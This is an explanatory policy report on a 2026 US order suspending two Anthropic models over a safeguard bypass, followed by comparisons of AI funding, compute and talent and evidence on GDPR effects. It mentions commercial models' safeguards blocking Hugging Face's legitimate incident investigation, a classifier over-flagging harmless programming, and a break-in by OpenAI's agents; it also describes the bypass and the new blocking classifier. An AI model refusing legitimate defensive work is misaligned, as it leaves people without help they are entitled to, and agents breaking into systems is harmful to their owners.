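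On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either of two AI models to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

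Americans were still formally allowed to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote again to lift the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he reserved the right to change the terms later. The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, so the public version, which has more safeguards, stayed offline while Mythos 5 returned for users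 the government had vetted.

Commerce ended the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited while Anthropic worked with the government to extend it to more of its American and foreign partners, so officials kept some influence over who could use the model after the licence requirement ended.

### An unusual use of export law

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. BIS normally publishes a rule that lists the controlled products and destinations, but with this kind of letter it tells one company that particular transactions need a licence. The requirement applies immediately and only to that company, and BIS doesn't have to publish a general standard.

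Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. These grounds had never before been used to restrict every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

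The law firm also questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls if the customer received no underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it didn't have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the order lasted only eighteen days, which left a court little time to decide.

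The November rule on data centres has a stronger basis, because its licence requirement applies to the supply of physical chips. But it also abolished the Diffusion Framework's control on model weights. The United States therefore ended the year with a detailed published rule on renting chips but no comparable rule for frontier models, though it can still restrict them by letter.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

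Anthropic disputed the danger from the first evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known software flaws. Before the launch, testers including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly.

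A later account, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that all could produce the same demonstration.

The government never explained its side as fully as Anthropic did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's first letter cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, and that his second mentioned "diversion risks". Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, describes a bypass that gave users unrestricted access to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working attack code, a more serious problem than the one Anthropic described.

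These accounts can't both be right about how much the bypass exposed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down, but others could check its specific claim by giving the same tasks to the models it named. The government may still have been right, since officials may have had classified reasons, but its silence means outsiders can't tell whether the order was proportionate.

### What changed before Fable 5 returned

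Anthropic's one definite change to Fable 5's defences was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a successful bypass would usually expose only low-risk material. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days of Fable 5's return, though their complaints don't show that the classifier was the cause.

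Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It will report serious bypasses and misuse quickly, provide computing power and staff for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. The company acknowledges that some of this continues nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order.

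The new classifier is a safety outcome by the definition used here, because it changed how Anthropic secures a model, but it was probably a small one. If eight other models could do what the bypass had unlocked in Fable 5, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, so fixing it took little away from them. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the eighteen days changed less than the scale of the shutdown would imply.

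Anthropic might have fixed the bypass without an order, since it had expected people to find such flaws and planned to update its defences as they did. The order very likely made the work more urgent, and it gave the government a say in when the fix was good enough. An instruction to fix the flaw within a week, with a shutdown only if Anthropic failed, might have produced the same classifier without cutting off anyone's access.

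The promise of earlier testing could matter more than the classifier, because it applies to future models that may be far more dangerous. But the promise is voluntary, and Anthropic hasn't said it would hold back a model if the testers objected.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It described the limit as a short-term step. Commerce had never sent OpenAI a public order, but the company had just seen its main rival, Anthropic, lose its newest products overnight. The order to Anthropic may not have been the deciding reason, since the administration had also set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models on 2 June. Delaying wider release makes a model safer only if the developer uses the time to find and fix problems.

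Even with these doubts, the speed of the episode supports the case for control. The US government got a modified safeguard, tests by its own experts and promises about future models in less than three weeks, while the European Commission spent its first four months with enforcement powers asking developers for information.

### What the order cost

Developers can't prepare for a standard that nobody has published. Lutnick did not say how serious a bypass must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent every bypass, and it warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds under a temporary export category, so that every developer knows which abilities concern the government.

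Anthropic has begun drafting criteria for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each bypass would be scored on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests are correct. A government could use such a scale to require a fix at one level and a withdrawal at a higher one. It would need to do its own scoring, because developers have an incentive to score their own flaws low.

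Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It asked for a process set in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Without such a process, researchers may hesitate to report flaws, because a company that tells the government about a flaw in a product its own customers use could now set off a worldwide shutdown.

Allies lost access along with everyone else, although Lutnick's stated legal concern was hostile intelligence services. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The two researchers worry most about defence against cyberattacks. If a country's attackers use frontier models and its defenders suddenly can't, an order meant to prevent attacks can make some of them easier. The researchers add that most successful intrusions still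 exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so the danger is greater in the future than it was during those eighteen days.

### Models that no government can recall

An order to a developer works only while the model stays on computers the developer controls. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, neither the developer nor its government can switch off that copy. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, with 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025 against 31 percent for American developers, according to Goujon and colleagues. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

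The value of controlling hosted models therefore depends on how far open models lag behind them. British and American government testers measured this gap in July 2026 using Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

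In a separate test on 41 flaws in widely used browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chose. The best closed models did so about twenty times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

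Control over American hosted models still keeps some dangerous abilities out of general reach, but only for a limited time. An order that pushes customers towards open-weight models could reduce safety, because the developer's monitoring and classifiers would no longer cover those customers. Goujon and colleagues think the June shutdown has made Chinese open models more attractive, although they don't measure how many customers switched.

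Safeguards can also push users toward Chinese open-weight models. Hugging Face asked commercial models to help it investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own computers to contain the attack.

China could close this route too. Beijing may become less willing to let its developers publish powerful models if people use them against Chinese targets. A middle power that relies on Chinese models would keep the versions it had already downloaded, but it might not get newer ones.

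### Encryption and satellite navigation

In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition and limited its export to keep adversaries from communicating in secret. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source programs. American companies lobbied against the rules, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. Open-weight models are similarly hard to contain because copying them costs almost nothing.

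Chips and the lithography machines used to make them can't be downloaded the way open models can, and running a large open model still takes a good deal of hardware. This is the best reason to expect chip controls to last longer than controls on models.

Chip controls won't last indefinitely, because a country that loses access starts to build its own supply. Foreign toolmakers still held about three quarters of China's chip equipment market in 2026. But sales by the five largest foreign suppliers had fallen at an annual rate of 3 percent over seven quarters, while those of the five largest Chinese suppliers grew by 36 percent. Beijing has a US$47.5 billion fund to help build its own chip industry. In the meantime, it can retaliate by withholding tungsten, magnets and other materials that equipment makers need.

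Allies look for alternatives too, as they did with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo despite its long alliance with the United States, Russia revived its own system, and China built another. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars to avoid depending on a free American signal.

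Woodward and Rogoyski expect frontier AI to cause similar duplication, because no promise of access is fully credible. But the alternative is much harder to build this time, because the joint allied model that Leicht describes would depend on chips that Washington could refuse to export, whereas Europe could launch Galileo without American permission.

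## How public AI budgets compare with private and foreign money, compute and talent

A country that wanted its own alternative to American models would need a great deal of money as well as chips. The shortfall in public budgets is hard to measure because many comparisons set one year of spending against ten, or money already paid against money only promised.

### Comparing like with like

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares US$20.4 billion of federal AI contracts and grants with US$285.9 billion of private investment in the United States, and concludes that public investment is modest. That is true, but the federal figure covers the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, while the private figure covers only 2025.

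If the two figures are taken at face value, private investors put in 14 times as much as the government, but calculating a fairer ratio takes three steps.

1. Federal agencies awarded US$5.05 billion in AI grants in 2024, US$0.69 billion in contracts and US$0.12 billion in "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract. That makes US$5.86 billion.
2. Stanford HAI reports that US private investment grew by 160.2 percent from 2024 to 2025. Dividing US$285.9 billion by 2.602 gives about US$110 billion for 2024.
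3. US$110 billion divided by US$5.86 billion is about 19.

From 2013 to 2024, private investment totaled about US$471 billion, 23 times the public total. The mismatched comparison therefore overstates government spending relative to private investment. The gap probably widened in 2025. Federal spending would have had to reach US$15 billion that year to keep the ratio of private to public money at 19, and if it stayed at its 2024 level, the ratio rose to 49.

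A comparison should also use figures from the same stage of spending on both sides. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts that mention AI and date from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed to pay, US$7.2 billion under these contracts. The contracts' potential value, the most that agencies could end up spending, was US$91.8 billion. Using potential value instead of obligations therefore makes government spending look almost thirteen times larger.

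Private funding figures have a similar weakness, because a company may spend money years after raising it. In mid-2026, Anthropic's cash still equalled about four fifths of everything it had raised.

Funding comparisons should use figures that cover the same things. The investment series in Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) excludes listed companies, capital spending, internal research and government funding. It includes mergers and acquisitions, which Stanford HAI reports separately, and adjusts for inflation, so its figures should not be joined with Stanford HAI's into a single series.

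These series exclude listed companies, which matters more each year. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have long belonged to listed companies, and SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026. Of the five large American developers that Epoch AI tracks, only OpenAI still raises money in a way these series count. A fall in private investment in 2027 might mean only that the biggest developers now sell shares to the public.

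### What governments spend

The defence share of US federal AI funding depends heavily on what is counted. By Stanford HAI's count, the Defense Department accounted for 74.1 percent of the money in federal AI contracts and other transaction agreements in 2024, but only 2.2 percent of the money in grants. Because grants were much larger, defence made up about 12 percent of the total. Denford and colleagues, who excluded grants and measured potential value, put the defence share at 98.9 percent.

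The health department and the National Science Foundation provided most of the grant money. The median AI grant between 2013 and 2024 was US$304,000, enough to buy and install seven AI chips at US$40,000 each. Grants of that size support university research in medicine and basic science, and give the government almost no say over how a company trains a frontier model. The contracts are more likely to give it influence, but one department accounts for nearly all their potential value, and its main demand of Anthropic was for fewer limits on use.

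European governments signed AI contracts worth up to about US$1.25 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The United Kingdom accounted for US$454 million and Germany for US$207 million, which was 40 percent of Germany's total since 2013. These figures use the maximum value of each contract because data on actual payments were patchy. They also exclude grants, which Stanford HAI could not count for Europe. In the United States, grants made up 86 percent of the 2024 total, and if the same were true of Europe, its spending would be about seven times the contract figure.

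The United Kingdom has since announced more AI funding in its October 2026 Budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, puts the package at more than £700 million. The items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) add up to about £621 million. The techUK figure is higher because it also includes a £60 million fund for AI projects across government and an extra £20 million for research procurement.

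About £415 million of the package is for security:

- £165 million for defences against biological threats
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find software vulnerabilities
- £60 million for national cyber defence.

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government outlined its plans on 24 October, two days after organisations around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. That timing helps explain these priorities.

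Most items in the package have no stated spending period, so its total can't be treated as an annual budget. Existing plans give a better idea of annual spending. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* describes £1.6 billion for AI over four years from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, an average of £400 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 Spending Review also set aside £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. The two sums may overlap, since UK Research and Innovation also delivers projects for the department in charge of the plan.

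The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates that each pound of public research money brings in £2 of private research money on average, across all research rather than AI alone (DSIT, 2025). If AI followed the average, £400 million a year of public money would bring in £800 million of private money, for a total of £1.2 billion. At US$1.30 to the pound, that is about US$1.56 billion, which is what Anthropic spent on compute every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

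South Korea budgets far more for its size. President Lee's proposal for 2027 included 21.3 trillion won (about US$16 billion) for AI, semiconductors and data centres, nearly twice the 2026 amount (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). That total excludes the 4.7 trillion won for frontier AI projects.

Parliament passed the budget on 2 December. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* reports that it gives the science ministry 29.7 trillion won, including 9.4 trillion for AI. This smaller figure, about US$7.1 billion, covers only one ministry, but it is easier to compare with other countries' AI budgets because it doesn't combine AI and chips. It exceeds the total Stanford HAI counted for the US federal government in 2024 and is four times what private investors put into South Korean AI companies in 2025.

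Canada's national AI strategy started in June 2026 with C$2.7 billion, according to Gowling WLG. The November budget proposes another C$1 billion over six years, starting in 2028–29, for research and development in AI and other sectors. In the private sector, Bell Canada plans to put C$52.5 billion into a single AI infrastructure hub in Saskatchewan, about nineteen times the strategy's initial funding. Both are multi-year commitments, so the comparison is reasonable.

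India's 100-billion-rupee AI mission has to support many projects. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 of 506 proposals for Indian models. Twelve were for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight were for small language models. Even if the whole mission budget went to these projects, they would get an average of only US$57 million each.

China's public spending is the hardest to measure, because much of it takes the form of investment. State-backed "guidance funds" aim to earn a return while promoting government priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they put US$184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of US$7.7 billion a year, though the amount in any particular year may have been very different. In March 2025 China announced a US$138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

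The table converts Canadian dollars at C$1.40 to the US dollar. None of the figures is strictly an outlay.

| Government | Amount | Period and status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US$5.9 billion | 2024, obligated | Federal grants, contracts and other agreements; about 12 percent defence |
| European countries except the UK | US$0.8 billion | 2024, contract maximums | No grants |
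| United Kingdom, research | £0.4 billion (US$0.5 billion) | Yearly average, 2026–2030, planned | National research funder |
| United Kingdom, Budget | £0.7 billion (US$0.9 billion) | October 2026, committed, mostly with no stated period | Security, investment and adoption |
| South Korea | 9.4 trillion won (US$7.1 billion) | 2027, budgeted | Science ministry |
| Canada | C$2.7 billion (US$1.9 billion) | From June 2026, multi-year commitment | Initial funding for the national strategy |
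| India | 100 billion rupees (US$1.1 billion) | Multi-year commitment | IndiaAI Mission |
| China | US$7.7 billion | Yearly average, 2000–2023, estimated | Guidance-fund investment in AI companies |
| Japan | No matching figure | Stanford HAI counts public spending only in the United States and Europe | |

### What companies and investors spend

Private investors put US$344.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Very large deals drove much of the growth. Stanford HAI recorded 5,505 investments in 2025, 28 of them over US$1 billion.

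| Private money | Amount (US$ billion) | Period and status |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in US AI companies | 285.9 | 2025, raised |
| Investment in European AI companies | 20.9 | 2025, raised |
| of which the United Kingdom | 5.9 | 2025, raised |
| Investment in Chinese AI companies | 12.4 | 2025, raised |
| Investment in Canadian AI companies | 4.3 | 2025, raised |
| Investment in Indian AI companies | 4.1 | 2025, raised |
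| Investment in South Korean AI companies | 1.8 | 2025, raised |
| Investment in Japanese AI companies | 1.1 | 2025, raised |
| OpenAI funding round | 40 | March 2025, announced |
| Anthropic funding round | 13 | September 2025, raised |
| SpaceX stock-market listing | 75 | June 2026, raised |
| Anthropic stock-market listing | 81.3 | November 2026, raised |
| All AI-related spending in the US | 840 | 2026, projected |
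| All AI-related spending in China | 220 | 2026, projected |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added. OpenAI's US$40 billion is part of the 2025 investment total, and companies fund some of the projected spending with money from these rounds and listings. The last two rows may include some public money.

Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 raised more than three times the 2025 total for all public offerings and purchases of minority stakes in AI. That total was US$22.6 billion, out of US$581.7 billion in corporate AI investment by Stanford HAI's broadest measure. The rest was private investment and acquisitions.

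The two projections for 2026 come from a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* reports that China's total consists of US$160 billion in capital spending and US$60 billion for training and running models. The team argues that comparing only capital spending by the largest technology companies, where the United States leads by about eight to one, exaggerates the American lead. The lead in total AI spending is less than four to one.

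The US lead looks larger on other measures. In 2025, private investment in AI companies was 23 times as high in the United States as in China, and Rhodium Group put the ratio for data-centre spending at ten to one. All four ratios may be accurate. Private investment understates China's effort because it excludes the guidance funds and spending by listed companies such as Alibaba. Total spending is the fairest basis for comparison in principle, but this total is a projection and doesn't separate public from private money.

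### How much of the money is foreign

Investment figures are usually grouped by the company's location rather than the investor's. When Singapore's GIC buys shares in Anthropic, its money counts toward the American total. Stanford HAI doesn't divide its country totals by investor nationality, so the share of the US$285.9 billion that came from abroad can't be determined from them.

Individual deals give a partial picture of foreign investment. GIC's investment of more than US$4.5 billion in Anthropic equals about half of all private investment in Singaporean AI companies from 2013 to 2025. Japan's SoftBank and the UAE-backed fund MGX were among the founding partners of Stargate, the infrastructure venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. The partners planned to invest between US$100 billion and US$500 billion in American data centres by 2029. That range is too wide to show the foreign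 share, and the partners had announced the money rather than secured it.

Foreign money is easier to identify when an American company builds abroad. In December 2025 Microsoft pledged US$17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, about fifteen times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Amazon promised more than US$35 billion by 2030, but only part of that is for AI because the plan also covers logistics. In Germany, Google plans to spend US$6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure from 2026 to 2029, or about US$1.6 billion a year. That is nearly eight times the value of the AI contracts that German public bodies awarded in 2024. Including German research grants would narrow the gap, but Stanford HAI could not count them.

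Much of what governments call national AI infrastructure depends on foreign companies. Stargate has partnerships in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway. Nvidia instead usually works with a country's own telecommunications companies to build what it calls AI factories. Both arrangements place computers in the country without necessarily making them nationally owned.

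### Three ratios

Anthropic's listing raised US$81.3 billion, between eleven and twelve times South Korea's 2027 AI budget of US$7.1 billion. But the budget covers one year, while the company can spend its proceeds over several. Anthropic's compute was costing about US$40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, so the proceeds would cover about two years of it. Spread over two years, they come to US$40.7 billion a year, just under six times South Korea's budget.

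The listing was almost ninety times as large as the United Kingdom's £700 million package (about US$0.9 billion), and the gap would be wider if the British money were spread over several years.

The same listing raised more than 1,000 times the annual budget originally planned for the UK AI Security Institute. The institute received £66 million for 2025/26, and the original plan gave it £60 million (US$78 million) a year until 2029/30, just enough to maintain its operations.

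If the institute spends all of the additional £120 million in the October Budget within the same four years, its average budget rises to £90 million a year, or US$117 million, and the ratio falls to about 700. Spreading Anthropic's proceeds over two years lowers it to about 350. Both adjustments are reasonable, and together they reduce the original ratio by two thirds.

Even a ratio of 350 to one is little evidence of whether the institute can do its job, because testing a model costs far less than training one and serving it to millions of customers. Staff numbers may be a better guide. At an assumed but plausible £200,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, £60 million would pay for 300 people and no computing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, roughly eighteen times as many, and most of them don't test models for danger. So the institute could be a serious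 check on a developer while spending a tiny fraction as much, provided it has access to the developer's models.

Developers can also provide access. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million it will receive from the government. Credits cost a developer less than their face value, but a laboratory that gets so much of its support from two companies may find it harder to criticise them.

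The last ratio compares a national model programme's budget with a developer's yearly compute bill. South Korea proposed spending 4.7 trillion won, or about US$3.5 billion, on frontier AI projects in 2027.

| Anthropic's compute spending | Amount | South Korea's proposal as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure, 2025 | US$7.3 billion | 48 percent |
| All compute, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | US$40 billion | 9 percent |
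| Research and training only, at the same rate | US$24 billion | 15 percent |

The research and training row assumes that this work still takes about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025. This row is the fairest comparison because it leaves out the compute Anthropic uses to serve customers, which a national programme doesn't need to match. Even so, the full proposed sum would cover less than two months of Anthropic's compute spending on research and training, and part of that sum will have to pay for staff and data.

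South Korea's spending compares better with what a leading AI company spent two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent US$4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, and South Korea would spend nearly as much in 2027. Because better chips do more computation for the same money, the programme might buy more compute than Anthropic had in 2025. It could plausibly produce a model as good as those of 2025 or somewhat better, but probably not one at the frontier in 2027.

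### Who owns the compute

Compute is even more concentrated than money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems. In early 2025, the United States had roughly 75 percent of their total performance and China about 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent, up from 40 percent in 2019, while the share held by governments and universities shrank. These shares are approximate because the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

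The American lead over China has probably grown since then. A split of 75 to 15 is five to one, but in 2025 the ratio of American to Chinese data-centre spending was ten to one. If the world's capacity doubles from 100 units to 200 and other countries keep a tenth of it, the United States and China share 90 new units. At ten to one, about 82 go to the United States and 8 to China, which brings their totals to 157 and 23, a ratio of close to seven to one. A count by location also excludes from China's total the chips that Chinese companies rent in countries such as Malaysia.

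The picture is very different when we count state-backed machines. The table shows Stanford HAI's count of AI supercomputers that were public or joint public-private projects by 2025.

| Region | State-backed AI supercomputers |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and the Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 |
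| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

Europe and Central Asia had three such machines in 2018, and an EU-led programme of joint purchases explains much of the increase since then. The region has slightly more of them than North America, but this count treats a modest research cluster the same as a national flagship. In early 2026, all the EU's public supercomputers together had far fewer AI chips than the single Amazon campus that serves Anthropic.

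Governments can get compute without owning it. Public bodies rent a good deal from commercial cloud companies, and some states attract foreign-backed projects that cost far more than most AI budgets. 김 describes a one-gigawatt facility in Abu Dhabi that the local company G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. At Epoch AI's estimate of US$38 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost more than five times South Korea's AI budget for 2027. As host, the emirate can gain power over the building and its electricity supply without paying for the whole project.

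### Where researchers go

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the latest year alone, according to Stanford HAI. These figures imply that about half of the total decline happened in the latest year, when the number fell from 55 to 11 for every 100 people who moved in 2017. Part of this sudden drop may reflect delays in recording moves, so it is worth checking against newer data.

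The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, although fewer researchers are arriving. International moves have slowed elsewhere too, as more people stay in their own country or region. In data on leading AI authors and inventors, the United States is the main destination, but its advantage is shrinking quickly. India, long a source of talent for American companies, now gains more of these people than it loses. The Middle East and North Africa have made smaller gains, helped by government policy and investment.

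The counts don't show how much of the fall comes from visa policy and how much from better jobs at home. But a government can restrict a rich AI company's hiring more by refusing visas than by charging for them. In the twelve months to September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about US$6.6 million per employee. A US$100,000 visa fee would be about 1.5 percent of that, which the company could easily pay for a researcher it badly wanted, though a university or small start-up might not be able to. If the government refused the visa, the company couldn't bring the researcher into the country however much it was willing to pay.

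Slower emigration is an opportunity for a middle power, but researchers also want enough chips to test their ideas, and DeepSeek's founder has complained of a shortage in China. Public skills programmes mostly serve purposes other than producing frontier researchers. Canada is spending C$162 million over five years on 10,000 work placements that help businesses adopt AI, an average of C$16,200 each. South Korea plans to train 2,000 specialists in chip design and the regional chip industry. Both programmes could strengthen the wider economy without adding many people who can train a frontier model.

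### What a ratio shows about influence

Money ratios are most useful for judging whether a state could build something for itself. South Korea's proposal is large enough for a serious national model but too small to keep pace with Anthropic. The ratios also show that no government in the public-spending table could use its present AI budget to become the main funder of a leading American developer.

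These comparisons are much less useful for measuring a government's power over a company. The cost of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic would be negligible in any of these tables. A grant's influence depends on the government's share of the recipient's funding, as with LawZero, rather than on the grant's size relative to national investment.

Chinese developers have kept their models close to the best American ones while spending far less, so a funding gap does not by itself show a capability gap.

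A large private sector can also make a state richer. South Korea's 2027 budget proposal included a 162.3 trillion won (about US$122 billion) fund for growth industries, young people, regional development and education. Stan reports that extra tax revenue from the chip boom will pay for most of it. The fund is 50% larger than Anthropic's listing, so South Korea's AI budget partly reflects the country's priorities, not just what it could afford.

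The US government has more power over frontier developers than any other government, but its economy could also lose more growth if strict safety rules led companies to invest less. The China Finance 40 Forum team expected rising investment by the big American cloud companies to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US economic growth in 2026. It put the contribution of AI capital spending to China's growth below 0.4 points.

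## Does regulation drive capital, developers and researchers elsewhere?

When companies warn that strict AI rules will drive business away, they can mean four things. Investors may fund companies in another country. A developer may move its research or headquarters. It may stay but release a product late in one market, or never release it there. Researchers may emigrate.

A government loses more influence when a developer moves its headquarters abroad than when it delays a product. The move takes the developer out of its home state's direct control, whereas a developer that keeps a product out of France for six months usually still wants French customers, so France keeps most of its influence. Most of the good evidence concerns investors and comes from privacy law rather than AI law.

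### European start-ups after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies may use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The United States had no equivalent federal law, so economists could compare EU and US start-ups before and after that date.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, examines how the GDPR affected venture investment, using deals from January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Because the figure is relative, the number of European deals may have fallen by less. For example, if deals rose 10 percent in the United States and fell 19 percent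 in the EU, the EU would end up about 26 percent below where the American trend would have taken it.

The relative fall was 31 percent for ventures that depended heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. Companies selling to consumers lost more than companies selling to businesses. The effects were largest in the first six months, and some lasted through the next six months.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, looked at which investors pulled back after the GDPR took effect. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent in number and 13.2 percent in value, relative to deals in US ventures. The declines for European investors were smaller and not statistically significant. NBER's summary of the paper, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), puts the lost American investment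 at about US$1.6 billion a year and reports that the pullback eased over time.

Some American money came back in another form. US investors more often joined deals that a European investor led, which gave them a partner who understood the local rules. Jia and colleagues estimate that such joint deals became about 37 percent more likely. (The NBER summary gives 37 percentage points, which would be a much bigger change.)

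In a comparison of two regions, anything else that hit European start-ups in 2018 would look like an effect of the GDPR. In December of that year, for example, Germany lowered the stake at which it could review some purchases by investors from outside the EU. In a revised version of their paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) added a third comparison, between industries that rely heavily on data and industries that don't, to cancel out any shock that hit all European industries equally. They still found a relative decline of 19.2 percent in financing rounds that had American investors but no European ones. This figure measures a different kind of deal from the 20.6 percent, so their similarity is partly a coincidence.

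Jia and Wagman, who co-wrote the 2025 version, had support from the Data Catalyst Institute, though the method is standard and the result is plausible. The data end in 2019, before the pandemic and the AI boom. The study measures where investors put money, not where companies went. Jia and colleagues say promising European start-ups might relocate to find finance, but they don't test this.

### The apps that disappeared

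In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that the GDPR made about a third of apps leave the store and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2 percent.

According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), about 100,000 apps a quarter left the store in the year before the law took effect and 600,000 a quarter immediately afterwards. The apps that left had a combined market share of only about 3.3 percent. Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that were never released. Nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so when developers release fewer, users lose some successful ones too. The number of new apps that became successful fell by about 40 percent.

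The study had no untreated group to compare with, because the GDPR covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based. That makes it hard to separate the law's effects from those of Google's own decisions. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google had begun to remove outdated and low-quality apps from its Play Store on a large scale. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, another half a million by the end of April, and about 750,000 between 19 May and October. By those figures, around 45 percent of the drop came before the law applied.

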